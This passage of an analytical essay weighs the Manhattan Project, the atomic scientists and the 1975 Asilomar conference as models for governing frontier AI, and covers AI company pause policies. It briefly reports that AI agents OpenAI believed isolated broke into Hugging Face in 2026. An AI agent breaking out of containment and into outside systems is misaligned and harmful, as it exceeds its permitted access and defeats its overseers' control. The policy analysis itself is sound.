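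Secrecy would also be harder to impose on frontier AI. In 1942 the government could classify a field that a few hundred physicists understood. Much of AI research is public, researchers change employers often, and companies release their models to customers all over the world. A government could probably still hide new algorithms and the weights of the best models, but not the large part of the field that is already widely known.

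### The case for a state-led project

The best-known case for a Manhattan Project for AI is *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays published in June 2024 by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. He argued that letting a start-up build superintelligence makes no more sense than letting Uber improvise the atomic bomb would have. He expected the US government to step in by 2027 or 2028. It might draw the leading laboratories into a joint effort, much as the Pentagon works with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, rather than seize them.

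Aschenbrenner's argument for a national programme depends on how fast he expects AI to improve. He thinks that once AI systems can do AI research, they will make a decade's progress in about a year, and that whoever controls the resulting systems will have a decisive military advantage. A company with such systems would hold something more dangerous than most armies, and he thinks it could not stop Chinese intelligence from stealing them. A government, by contrast, can vet staff, guard buildings, cut networks off from the internet and prosecute spies.

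He also cares about who is in charge. Elected leaders have long experience of commanding dangerous forces and answer to voters, courts and a legislature, while the head of a start-up answers to a board. At some point in that year, developers may need to stop for several months because the systems are behaving strangely. A single national project with a comfortable lead could stop, but a company with three close competitors will be tempted to carry on.

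This argument is strong for readers who accept its premise about speed, which seems less far-fetched now than it did in 2024. The break-ins of 2026 also support his case, because a state laboratory might have run its tests more carefully. But the public learned about those incidents from the companies and from METR. A secret project would presumably have classified them, so the outsiders best placed to spot a dangerous mistake would not have known to look for one.

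The argument is weakest where it relies on an American lead over China. Aschenbrenner wants a national project partly so that the United States has enough of a lead to slow down for safety, but announcing one would signal to China that the United States is trying to win. China could respond by starting its own project or, if the logic of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) holds, by sabotaging the American one. Either response would reduce the lead that was supposed to allow time for safety work. Merging the American laboratories would end the race among them, which has some value, but it could make the race between the two countries worse.

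The Manhattan Project offers little guidance on stopping a national AI programme. It continued after the defeat of Germany, which its scientists had feared would get the bomb first. Because the project had a single chain of command, one man could have stopped it, but he decided to continue.

Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, worries about individuals' power to act alone in both nuclear weapons and AI. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone. Gibbons argues that the heads of frontier AI companies also act alone when they release models that others may use for cyberattacks or biological weapons, and that these decisions could eventually harm millions of people. She finds the nuclear comparison useful for drawing attention to this power, but adds that nuclear history has no equivalent to the public release of such a capability.

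Her concern is a reason to take the decision away from company heads, as Aschenbrenner wants, but not a reason to give it to a president instead. She notes that members of Congress have proposed requiring more than one person to agree to a nuclear first strike, and that some other nuclear powers already require this. A national AI project could have a similar rule, requiring a board or court to approve each major step. This would probably slow the project, since much of Groves's speed came from not having to ask for approval.

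Gibbons names the Manhattan Project framing as one of three parts of the nuclear analogy that analysts have examined too little. She wants the US government to have space and time to deal with the threats from advanced AI. Officials who promise a Manhattan Project are promising speed, and a programme that reaches the dangerous stage sooner can't easily give the government more time.

### Private money

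The economic historian Adam Tooze thinks the comparison fails mainly because of who pays. In his Financial Times column of October 2026, he argues that the Manhattan Project was a model of state-run industrial policy and opened an era of government-funded research at large universities. He notes that the Trump administration and Elon Musk strongly oppose that system. Private companies developed AI from the technology behind search engines and online advertising. They first paid for it from their large cash reserves, but turned to Wall Street as costs rose.

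Private contractors made a great deal of money from the nuclear arms race. Tooze cites a Brookings Institution estimate that the United States spent about $5.5 trillion on it between 1940 and 1996, in 1990s dollars, and says that contractors worked to keep Washington alarmed enough to go on paying. So private interests distorted nuclear policy too, but the contractors needed the government to keep buying, whereas AI companies can raise much of their money elsewhere.

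Tooze (2026), in *Chartbook 477 Against historic normalization*, reports a colleague's remark that winding down the Manhattan Project would not have caused a huge stock market crash. The project's funding supports this, since it cost 0.4% of GDP at its peak and pension funds had no money in it. AI investment may average nine times that share of GDP for eight years, so a government that ordered a halt would have to worry about jobs, bondholders and share prices as well as China.

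Tooze's objection is better than the usual one that AI is not a weapon, because it identifies private finance as a reason AI development is hard to stop. A state can cancel a project it owns and pays for. But the argument can also support a state project. If private finance makes stopping too painful, a government might buy the most dangerous part of the business, as the US government owned Hanford, and leave the rest to the market. That would remove the profit motive from the most important decisions. It would be expensive, and investors would still need to find uses for their data centres.

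Tooze also complains that the comparison is comforting. People tend to choose historical stories that ended tolerably well, and those who talk about the Manhattan Project say much less about Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Trump's order fits this description, since it recalls the victory of 1945 but mentions neither city. Tooze's complaint fits the Commission less well, because its members used the project to alarm Congress about China. Still, both drew on a story that Americans know ended in victory for the United States.

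### Why the bomb

*Trump Administration Launches 'Genesis Mission' to Boost Science through AI* (McKenzie, 2025) reports that officials compared the scale of Genesis with both the Apollo programme and the Manhattan Project, but Trump cited only the Manhattan Project in his order. When the Commission made its recommendation a year earlier, Lovely relayed a social media comment that it was telling that nobody had called it an Apollo Project.

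Apollo has several strengths as a model. It was a race against a communist rival, it relied on contractors, and its peak cost relative to the economy was about the same as the Manhattan Project's. It was also civilian, the public could watch it on television, and it had an unusually clear finish line. But the Soviet Union lost prestige by coming second and otherwise went on much as before, which makes Apollo a poor analogy for arguing that losing the AI race would be a disaster.

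The order gives a partial explanation, which is that the Department of Energy and its laboratories grew out of the Manhattan Project. Apollo was a NASA programme. The department would naturally appeal to its own past when it wants its staff to take up a new mission.

But the department also helped to start the Human Genome Project, which sequenced human DNA between 1990 and 2003. That project looks much more like Genesis than the Manhattan Project does. Many laboratories worked on shared data in peacetime, with a modest budget, and a private company, Celera, competed with them towards the end. The scientists agreed in 1996 to publish new sequences within a day. Several countries took part, including China, which sequenced about 1% of the genome.

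The genome project would have been a more useful comparison for running a scientific platform. Officials could have learned from it how to get rival laboratories to put their data into one format, one of the obstacles CSIS identifies, and what to do when a company wants to own results that the public also paid for. Trump's order also directs officials to look for opportunities to work with scientists abroad. Groves's project had British and Canadian partners, but he limited their involvement where he could, which makes it a poor model for sharing data.

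The genome project had no enemy and suggests 13 years of careful work, but a president who wants agencies to give up staff and computers within 270 days needs a more urgent comparison. The Manhattan Project provides a rival and a deadline, and it reminds Americans of a time when their government could build whole towns in secret within months. That government had emergency powers and a world war to help it. CSIS points out that Genesis has neither, and has to reform old institutions where the wartime generation could set up new ones.

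## The atomic scientists as a measure of AI developers' responsibility

People also use the history of the bomb to judge the individuals who build AI. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, largely written by the Hungarian-born physicist Leo Szilard, telling President Roosevelt that a uranium bomb might be possible and hinting that Germany was interested. An essay republished by Portside praises the letter as the nuclear age's "first great act of scientific responsibility". *Are you really in a race?* (Belfield, 2022) treats it as a tragedy and reports that Einstein came to see his involvement as the greatest mistake of his life.

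AI developers can draw three conflicting lessons from the atomic scientists. In 1939, Szilard reasoned that the dangerous thing should be built first, because otherwise a worse actor would build it. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist, joined the Manhattan Project for much the same reason but left in 1944, so people cite him in favour of refusing or quitting. Oppenheimer built the bomb and then campaigned for international control of it. A researcher with a job offer from an AI company has to choose among these lessons, and following one scientist's example doesn't settle the choice, because Szilard alone kept the idea of a chain reaction secret for six years, lobbied for a bomb, and then petitioned President Truman to hold back from using it.

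Michael Nielsen, a scientist who once worked at Los Alamos, recommends understanding how the thinking of the Manhattan Project's participants changed before judging them. In *Prefatory remarks on 'Oppenheimer'* (2023), he notes that people now defend the project by saying that it saved lives in 1945 or that deterrence has kept the peace since. Those reasons played little or no part in the early thinking of most participants, who joined because of Germany.

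### The race with Germany

In 1939 it was reasonable to fear a German atomic bomb. German chemists had discovered fission, and Germany had excellent physicists and control of uranium mines in Czechoslovakia. But in June 1942 the German leadership decided against a crash programme. Belfield gives three reasons. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, and the physicists expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war. Germany needed the materials and workers for other weapons. And Werner Heisenberg, the leading physicist on the German project, could not guarantee that fission would not ignite the atmosphere.

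The US Army took over the American project that summer, so the United States spent nearly all the project's money racing a country that had dropped out. The scientists didn't know this, and Belfield thinks they were arguably right to start. A companion article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’*, says more firmly that they were right in 1942, given how little they knew. One reader of Belfield's essay argued that even an uncertain prospect of a Nazi bomb justified the effort. Another objected that he had concentrated on cases that suited him and said little about cases where a country underestimated its rival, such as the American belief that the Soviet Union would need a decade to build a bomb. Belfield replied that he was claiming only that very clever people can end up in a mistaken race, not that such races are the norm.

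He thinks the mistake may have brought nuclear weapons forward by about a decade. Nobody can check this, because it depends on whether another country would have started its own crash programme.

Without a war, Congress would have found spending on that scale hard to justify. But fission was public knowledge, and the Soviet Union had able physicists.

In late 1944, investigators following the Allied armies into Europe found that the Germans had done little work on a bomb. Rotblat had kept working in case the Germans found a shortcut. In an account quoted in the biography *Joseph Rotblat*, he says that he resigned as soon as he learned that the Germans had given up long before. The Independent reports that he had also overheard an American general say that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Joseph Rotblat's Interview*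 describes him as the only scientist to leave the project for moral reasons.

The others had several reasons to stay. The war with Japan was still going on, and after years of work many wanted to see whether the bomb would explode. The Diff, a newsletter, mentions another motive, which few would have admitted to: they didn't want to have wasted an enormous sum on something that contributed nothing to the war. Some also had higher hopes, and Oppenheimer (1953), in *Atomic Weapons and American Policy*, recalled an impression that the bomb might end wars on that scale.

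An AI scientist writing in Scientific American dates the end of the German effort to 1944. The slip is understandable, but it makes the atomic scientists look better than they should, because it implies that their mistake lasted a few months rather than more than two years.

### What would show that an AI race is real

Belfield says that anyone who calls for a crash AI programme should be highly confident that a rival already has one. The German case shows how demanding that standard is, because Germany had capable physicists, a uranium project and a motive throughout the war, but no crash programme. Good Chinese AI companies and an official ambition to lead the field are therefore weak evidence that the Chinese state has a crash programme to build superintelligence, since we would expect to see both even if it did not.

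Better evidence would be something that a crash programme needs and ordinary business doesn't. Belfield suggests watching whether top researchers stop publishing, where compute is and how it is used, and how much governments spend, along with ordinary espionage. In a Chinese sprint, the state might order chips moved from many companies into one project, well-known researchers might suddenly go silent, and state spending might approach the Manhattan Project's share of GDP. Evidence against a sprint would include chips staying with competing companies to serve their customers, and the free release of leading models' weights, since a government hoping to win by surprise probably wouldn't give its best models away.

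In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing work on fission. He correctly inferred that the Americans had a secret project and wrote to Stalin urging him to start a Soviet one. His letter shows how a government that hides its work to protect a lead can attract another competitor.

Impressive demonstrations are worse evidence of a rival's AI progress than chip counts. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists cites the AI expert Missy Cummings, who warns that a country can fake AI progress fairly easily and that rivals may then spend heavily to match something that doesn't exist. Counting chips might show whether a rival has a crash programme at all, though not how good its algorithms are.

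The race among American AI companies is clearly real, but it differs from the race with Germany in another way. The American project had no influence on Germany's decision in 1942, whereas each AI company is part of the reason its competitors hurry. Someone who founds a company so that a careful developer wins the race also gives the other companies one more rival.

### Why people build what they fear

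In *Why would anyone build it?*, the law professor Roberto Tallarita (2026) searches Richard Rhodes's history *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* for the builders' reasons for making the bomb. He finds them eerily similar to the reasons AI developers give now, and concludes that if superintelligence is feasible, people will very probably build it.

One reason is inevitability. Oppenheimer said that scientists find deep things because it was possible to find them. If so, Tallarita points out, it is pointless to ask whether anybody should build the bomb. But even if somebody would have built one eventually, the scientists who lobbied Roosevelt influenced the timing, helping to decide that it would arrive in 1945, in the middle of a war.

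Another argument for building a weapon is that the enemy will build it. In 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two physicists in Birmingham, wrote that an atomic bomb would probably kill so many civilians that Britain might not want to use it. They still recommended building one, because Germany might be doing so and the best answer to a German bomb would be the threat of a British one. They were arguing for a deterrent, but five years later the United States dropped two bombs on Japan, which had no atomic bomb. Scientists who build a weapon for defence do not decide whether its owner will use it that way, and the same is true of engineers at an AI company.

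Tallarita also describes nuclear weapons as a marker of national power, which better explains why governments want them than why physicists made them. His last reason here is that people can't quite believe in the danger. In 1904 the chemist Frederick Soddy told an audience that whoever controlled atomic energy could destroy the earth, but he did not think this was likely. Similarly, Tallarita admits that he has worried about superintelligence since 2015 but that it has not meaningfully changed his life.

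At a party, a senior person at an AI start-up gave Nielsen a less high-minded reason, saying that humanity had about a 50% chance of extinction from AI, but "in the meantime I get to have a nice house and car".

### Leaving and campaigning

Rotblat's resignation had little effect at the time because hardly anyone knew the reason for it. Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear planner whom Belfield quotes, writes that officials kept Rotblat quiet by threatening to deport him.

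Jacob Coxon left much more publicly, announcing on X in September 2026 that he was quitting the industry. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he considers the companies' safety work real but inadequate, and that he says researchers who see the hazards carry on because they believe a competitor would move faster. *AI Safety Is Having a Moment* (Thompson, 2026) reports that dozens of politicians called for new safety rules after the news. The publicity probably mattered more than the lost labour, since a company can replace one researcher.

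Coxon's case for leaving also differs from Rotblat's. Rotblat accepted the argument for racing and left when he learned there was no race, whereas Coxon left while his colleagues still believed they were in one.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and is staying there, replied that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10% and said that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

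Arthur Compton, who directed the Chicago part of the Manhattan Project, remembered using a far stricter standard. Common Dreams' *No, We Don't Need a New Manhattan Project for AI* quotes him recalling that it would be better to accept Nazi rule than to run a real chance of a bomb igniting the atmosphere. In a 1959 interview, he put the acceptable risk at about three in a million. Hubinger's estimate is more than 30,000 times higher than that.

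The two numbers measure different things. Physicists could calculate whether the atmosphere would burn, and *People Must Take Responsibility For Their Actions* (Tallinn, 2015) calls that work probably the first research on existential risk. Hubinger was giving his personal judgement of the risk from every developer's AI, which might not fall if he resigned. But by Compton's standard nobody should be building superintelligence, so those who stay at AI developers have to argue that their presence makes the outcome safer. That argument is easier to believe from somebody who studies how to control models than from somebody who makes them more capable.

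Other employees have campaigned from inside their companies. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reports that in July more than 1,200 people at frontier companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition asking the US government to create international tools for slowing AI if it starts to advance beyond human control. Szilard's petition of July 1945 had 70 signatures and never reached Truman. Oppenheimer had much better access to the government, but a month earlier he and three other senior scientists had advised it that they saw no acceptable alternative to military use of the bomb.

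Oppenheimer's later campaigns mostly failed. The United Nations never adopted the international plan he helped to write. In 1949 he and several colleagues opposed a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb, and Truman overruled them. Belfield notes that the opponents kept taking part in the programme, though they could have threatened to leave.

The scientists did win one important fight. In 1945 the War Department backed a bill that many of them thought would leave the army with too much control of atomic energy. Younger scientists went to Washington to lobby against it, although Oppenheimer had supported it, and in 1946 Congress gave control to a civilian commission instead. The AI petitioners have a harder task because they want an international mechanism, not changes to a domestic bill that Congress could amend. But they have the advantage of asking before anyone has built the technology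 they fear.

### Presidents and company heads

Oppenheimer could advise on the bomb, but only the president could order its use. Gibbons compares the president's authority to a company head's power to release a model, but notes that a launch order could kill huge numbers of people within half an hour, while a released model does damage later, through people who misuse it.

This difference makes the company head's power harder to defend in one respect. The usual argument for letting a president decide alone is that enemy missiles might leave only minutes to respond. No AI company faces a deadline like that. A company could wait weeks for a regulator or an outside board to agree to a release and lose only some ground to competitors. Gibbons cites polling in which most Americans were uncomfortable with sole authority even over nuclear weapons, although the president, unlike a company head, is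 elected.

### If AI is a bomb, who should own it?

The comparison can also be used against the companies that make it. Governments don't let private firms own nuclear weapons, so a chief executive who likens AI to the bomb gives the state a reason to take over the company. Critics of Anthropic made this argument in early 2026.

Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon originally required the military to follow the company's usage policy. Astral Codex Ten's *The Pentagon Threatens Anthropic* recounts that in January the Pentagon asked to replace this requirement with permission to use the models for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic wanted guarantees that the military would not use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that kill without a human decision. The Pentagon refused, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared the company a "supply chain risk", a label the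 government had previously used only for foreign adversaries. Anthropic went to court to overturn the designation.

Ben Thompson, who writes the business newsletter Stratechery, thought Anthropic should have expected something like this. Gruber (2026) quotes his argument at length. Thompson argues that some capabilities, such as nuclear weapons, are powerful enough to limit what the United States can do. If AI is one of them, he says, Anthropic is building a power base that could rival the American military. He grants that current models are nowhere near that powerful, but says Amodei predicts they will be. In that case, he concludes, the company must accept a subordinate position, or the government "either destroys Anthropic or removes Amodei". The journalist Nilay Patel called this a case for fascism. Gruber took it as a case against rule by corporations, but complained that Congress was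 absent from the affair.

*AI's Oppenheimer Moment* (Torenberg, 2026), published by the venture capital firm a16z, makes the argument through a story. In 1945 a private company called McBombalds offers Truman its two atomic bombs, with a switch that disarms them near cities. Most readers will feel that Truman should not have to accept this, but his position differs from the Pentagon's. McBombalds is the only supplier of a product with one use, and the story is set in the last months of a world war. The Pentagon could buy AI from Anthropic's competitors, and Anthropic's two restrictions left it free to use the company's models for nearly everything else.

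Wiblin (2026), who hosts a podcast on global problems, replies to Thompson that powerful governments may well crush companies that defy them, but that this doesn't make it right. He also doubts that the comparison with the bomb explains what the government did. Officials who thought companies were building private nuclear weapons would try to control the whole industry, guard against theft by China and ask Congress for new laws. Instead, the government punished one company, Anthropic, over a contract, then accepted from OpenAI the same termination conditions it had called intolerable.

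Wiblin's reply is convincing about the dispute, but it doesn't refute Thompson's broader argument. If a company could build something that rivalled the American military, few people would want its board to have the final say, but that leaves open which part of the state should. In 1946 an act of Congress took the bomb out of both private hands and the army's. In 1954 Congress let companies own nuclear reactors under licence, while the government kept the weapons. The nuclear precedent therefore supports public control of the most dangerous systems and licences for the rest, but not a defence secretary's use of a procurement label to win an argument about contract terms.

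The argument also depends on AI being like the bomb in the relevant way. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* points to electricity, which every modern army needs and which private companies mostly produce. AI in early 2026 was closer to electricity in this respect. A superintelligence might not be. Amodei also can't easily use the nuclear comparison to ask for export controls and then reject it when asked who should own his models. He has accepted part of what the comparison implies, since Axios reports that in July he called for mandatory safety testing.

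### Investors, governments and users

After the war Oppenheimer told Truman that he felt he had blood on his hands. Truman was contemptuous and later called him a crybaby in a letter. Torenberg recounts the film version, in which Truman says that the people of Hiroshima care about who dropped the bomb, not who built it. The remark is harsh, but Truman's government did choose to use the weapon, and stories about tormented physicists tend to draw attention away from that decision. Common Dreams quotes Rotblat as saying that scientists had "a great deal to answer for", but in the same passage he blamed a state that had taken over their work to gain political dominance.

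The analogy leaves out investors, because the Manhattan Project had none. *Two Anthropics* discusses Anthropic's finances alongside its claim that a careful laboratory must compete at the frontier. The company raised $124 million in May 2021, and by February 2026 investors valued it at $380 billion. People who bought shares at that valuation will not readily agree to a pause, which fits Tooze's view that private money makes AI hard to stop.

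Focusing on the leaders also shifts the debate from power to sincerity. Doctorow (2026), in *AI’s big beasts aren’t really scared of their products*, argues that the companies really fear competition and want protection from it. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, replies that many of the same people gave the same warnings before they had companies. He also cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics, in which over half saw at least a 10% chance of extinction or something similarly bad. Alexander has the better evidence about what the leaders believe. But a sincere chief executive still has to satisfy investors and may benefit from rules that keep competitors out.

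Governments also help create the pressure to race. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, describes how AI's promoters cite the Manhattan Project to make any restraint on companies look unpatriotic. Officials who accept that argument and offer support without conditions are responsible for the results. Users bear some responsibility too, since much of the harm Gibbons describes requires someone to misuse a model. A company that can foresee the misuse is also to blame.

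Responsibility for AI is probably more widely shared than it was for the bomb. Secrecy kept most of the Manhattan Project's workers and most of Congress from knowing that a bomb was being built. AI companies have publicly warned of AI's risks, so their employees, investors and government customers can't claim they didn't know.

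## The 1975 Asilomar conference as a model for self-regulation by AI researchers

People who hope that AI researchers can restrain themselves often cite the molecular biologists who agreed to limit their own research before anyone had been harmed and without a law forcing them to. In July 1974, eleven of them publicly asked colleagues around the world to stop certain genetic engineering experiments, and the colleagues stopped. Seven months later, about 140 scientists met at Asilomar, on the California coast, and agreed on rules for resuming the experiments. Most of the atomic scientists, by contrast, campaigned for control of the bomb only after they had built it.

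### From the pause to the rules

In 1972 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, joined DNA from a monkey virus that can cause cancer in animals to DNA from a bacterium. Scientists call such combinations recombinant DNA. The natural next step was to put the result into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut and that laboratories use routinely. Robert Pollack, a biologist at Cold Spring Harbor in New York, telephoned Berg to warn him that this would be dangerous. Berg was annoyed, but after talking to colleagues he postponed the experiment.

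By 1973 other scientists had found much easier ways to make recombinant DNA. Berg later said it had become simple enough for a high-school class, so one careful scientist's decision no longer protected anybody. In their 1974 letter, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues urged other scientists to "join us in agreeing not to initiate" two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would put DNA from animal viruses into bacteria. Many scientists thought the letter was a mistake, but everybody seems to have complied. In *Doomsday*, TIME could find no similar attempt at self-policing since 1939, when a few physicists asked colleagues to stop publishing atomic data.

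Sixteen journalists and a few lawyers attended the four-day conference in February 1975. One of the lawyers, Alexander Capron, remembers scientists queuing for the payphone to tell colleagues at home about the exciting experiments they had just heard about, according to Michigan Public's *50 years after a seminal conference, big questions about biotechnology remain* (2025).

The participants knew very little about the dangers. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015), a case study for MIRI, lists their worries: gut bacteria that cause cancer, *E. coli* that make botulinum toxin, and infections that antibiotics can't cure. Most participants thought such accidents unlikely, but nobody could say how unlikely. James Watson, a co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, had signed the 1974 letter but then changed his mind. He heckled the others, saying they couldn't even measure the risks.

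The scientists at Asilomar also worried about the consequences for themselves. On the last evening, the law professor Roger Dworkin explained what might happen to scientists and their universities if recombinant DNA hurt somebody. Grace reports that the talk frightened the audience and encouraged them to produce recommendations the next day. Other lawyers warned that if the scientists didn't act, less sympathetic people would. The organisers had planned to avoid a vote because they didn't expect consensus, but the participants insisted on one and overwhelmingly approved the recommendations, though Watson voted against them.

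The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* sets out four levels of containment to match the estimated danger of each experiment.

| Level of risk | Type of experiment | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Scientists can assess the hazard accurately and expect it to be tiny | Laboratory coats, prompt disinfection, no eating or smoking |
| Low | The new organism is unlikely to be much more harmful than the original | No pipetting by mouth, and safety cabinets for work that creates aerosols |
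| Moderate | The new organism could well cause disease or ecological damage | Gloves, negative air pressure, and bacteria that grow poorly outside the laboratory |
| High | The damage could be severe | Airlocks, showers on leaving, treated air and waste, and rigorously tested bacteria |

Scientists were to put off some experiments, such as those with toxin genes or DNA from highly dangerous germs. For other experiments, the organisers trusted most in biological barriers, which were strains of bacteria and viruses too weak to survive outside the laboratory. They wanted precautions to be strictest at first and to change as evidence came in.

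In July 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, issued guidelines based on these recommendations. For one class of weakened *E. coli*, they set a standard that only about one bacterium in 100 million should survive outside the laboratory. Scientists had to follow the guidelines to get NIH money, which paid for most of the research.

### Whether the rules worked

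Defenders of Asilomar can point out that the biologists went from the letter to official guidelines in only two years. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* credits the guidelines with avoiding potential problems while leaving researchers as free as possible. Scientists soon found that the dangers were minimal, so the NIH loosened the rules, which by 2015 placed few constraints on recombinant DNA research. A law might have been much harder to change. Berg also thought that scientists had earned public trust by raising the problem themselves.

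The same history gives the impression that no proposed legal control on the research passed at any level of government. But Grace mentions that Cambridge, Massachusetts, the home of Harvard and MIT, imposed its own ban and then set up a review board made up mostly of non-scientists.

Grace is more cautious about what the conference achieved. The dangers turned out to be almost non-existent, so nobody knows whether the precautions would have stopped a real one. The weakened bacteria were also hardier than their makers believed. She imagines organisms escaping about once a month and safety rules that halve the chance of an outbreak. The rules would halve the harm from an organism that causes a brief stomach ache, but they would delay the outbreak of one that can destroy civilisation by only about a month. This matters for AI because the people who invoke Asilomar are often worried about extinction,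 and partial containment helps much less against that than against ordinary accidents.

She also doubts that the scientists would have shut down their field if the evidence had looked worse. Some believed that nobody should ever constrain science, and nearly all of them wanted to get back to work. Several participants noticed that people considered their own experiments safe while agreeing that other people's might not be. Pollack, who had raised the alarm about Berg's work, said he would probably have explained away the danger if the work had been his own.

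Some participants thought even this much caution was excessive. Boyer called the conference a nightmare, and his collaborator Stanley Cohen compared it to a witch hunt. Distillations, a history of science magazine, recounts that by 1977, with the public controversy still going on, Berg told a television interviewer that the pause had been right at the time but that he didn't know whether he would do it again.

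Asilomar is therefore good evidence that scientists can agree to a short pause and write sensible rules, but not that such rules can control something as dangerous as superintelligence might be.

### The Asilomar AI Principles and the pause letter

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, chose the same conference centre for a meeting on AI in January 2017. AI researchers, entrepreneurs, lawyers and philosophers discussed a set of principles, and the organisers kept the 23 that at least 90% of participants supported. One principle is that developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. Another is that people should plan for advanced AI with care proportionate to the profound change it could bring.

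Thousands of people signed the Asilomar AI Principles, including Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI, and in 2018 the California legislature passed a resolution endorsing them. *Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan, 2024) credits the principles with setting the agenda for later statements of AI ethics. But nobody could enforce them, and they were much vaguer than the rules of 1975. Those rules called for physical safeguards such as airlocks, so a biologist could tell whether her laboratory complied. It is harder to tell whether an AI company has followed a principle against cutting corners, because a company that releases a model a month early to beat a competitor can always say that it didn't cut any.

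The biologists had stopped work first and used the time to write rules, but in AI the principles came six years before the call to stop. In March 2023, a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, FLI cited the principles in an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause the training of more powerful systems for at least six months. It called on developers and outside experts to use the pause to write shared safety protocols, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not pause quickly.

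More than 30,000 people signed the letter, but no leading developer paused and no government required them to. Elon Musk signed it and announced his own AI company, xAI, that July. The letter helped make the idea of a pause respectable. Two months after it was published, the heads of three leading companies signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction risk, which didn't ask them to stop anything.

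The 1974 letter differs from the later AI letters mainly in who signed it. Berg and his colleagues were doing the research themselves, so they could begin the pause by suspending their own experiments. Most people who signed the FLI letter weren't training anything more powerful than GPT-4 and were asking others to pause. The AI company employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" were closer to Berg's position, but they asked the government to act and did not promise to stop work themselves.

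### Why the biologists could stop

The biologists worked in a small field where people knew one another. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan, told NPR that very few people did this kind of work in 1975, so they could more or less keep it under control. In one way frontier AI is even more concentrated, because only a handful of companies can afford to train the most capable models, and their chief executives could easily meet in one room. But these companies compete with one another, and some are in China. A biologist who stopped work in 1974 risked losing a discovery to a rival, while an AI company that stopped could lose its customers and investors.

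The NIH's grants also gave it leverage over nearly the whole field. AI companies get their money from investors and customers, who would mostly lose from a pause, and no single funder could impose one on every company. Control of advanced chips might give governments similar leverage, but the United States has used it to keep China behind rather than to make every buyer careful. Funding cannot fully explain what the biologists did, because scientists observed the 1974 pause before the NIH had attached any conditions to its grants.

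Commercial pressure was weak in 1975 but not absent. Cobb (2025) reports in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* that scientists from Merck, General Electric and the drug company Searle attended. A few weeks before the conference, Berg learned to his horror that Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco, had secretly sought a patent on a key technique. Cobb thinks that if this had come out in time, the scientists' self-regulation would have looked like a way to get rich quickly.

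Companies sometimes follow safety rules voluntarily. Grace found that biotechnology firms followed the NIH guidelines more rigorously than most universities did, although the guidelines didn't bind the firms. The firms could afford the equipment and had strong incentives to comply. But an airlock is a one-time expense that doesn't stop a company from selling insulin, whereas a pause in AI development would stop a company from building the product it most wants to sell.

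AI is also harder to contain. A weakened bacterium is unlikely to spread even if somebody spills it, but engineers have no equally reliable way to weaken an AI model while keeping it useful. Companies also build models to connect them to the outside world. Even the agents that OpenAI thought it had isolated broke into Hugging Face.

The biologists could tell which experiments to avoid from their ingredients. If the DNA came from a toxin gene, the experiment had to wait, and the scientist knew this before starting. AI has no ingredient that identifies dangerous work as clearly. A limit on compute is the nearest substitute, but it can't separate dangerous training runs from harmless ones. The biologists' pause also covered only a few types of experiment, so they could carry on with most of their work.

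Fear of lawsuits and legislation may be easier to reproduce. According to AI companies' own accounts of American politics, that fear was weak in early 2026. California's suit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack could eventually have an effect like that of Dworkin's talk, especially if other states follow.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 was the most serious attempt to bring this kind of restraint to an AI company. It set out AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on the biosafety levels that grew out of Asilomar. Anthropic would test its models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and more capable models would need stronger safeguards. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before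 reaching the next level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original policy as saying that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" when safety work falls behind.

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped that promise. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it "cannot commit" to following the second list on its own. It will publish safety goals, which it calls public goals and not hard commitments. It will also publish reports on the risks of its models every three to six months, and outside experts will review some of them. Anthropic has also made promises that apply only when it can be confident that other developers are doing the same.

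Anthropic says the reason is a collective action problem. If one developer pauses while the others continue, the least careful developers set the pace, and the one that paused can no longer do research on the best models. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

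This argument has some force, because a pause by one company might reduce the total danger only a little, and might even increase it. But every leading developer can make the same argument about the others, and if they all accept it, nobody stops. In 1974 Berg and his colleagues stopped without waiting to see whether anybody else would. They had little to lose from a few months' delay and good reason to expect other researchers to join them. Anthropic's conditional promises are a sensible response to its harder position, but they depend on a way to check what competitors are doing, which AI companies don't yet have.

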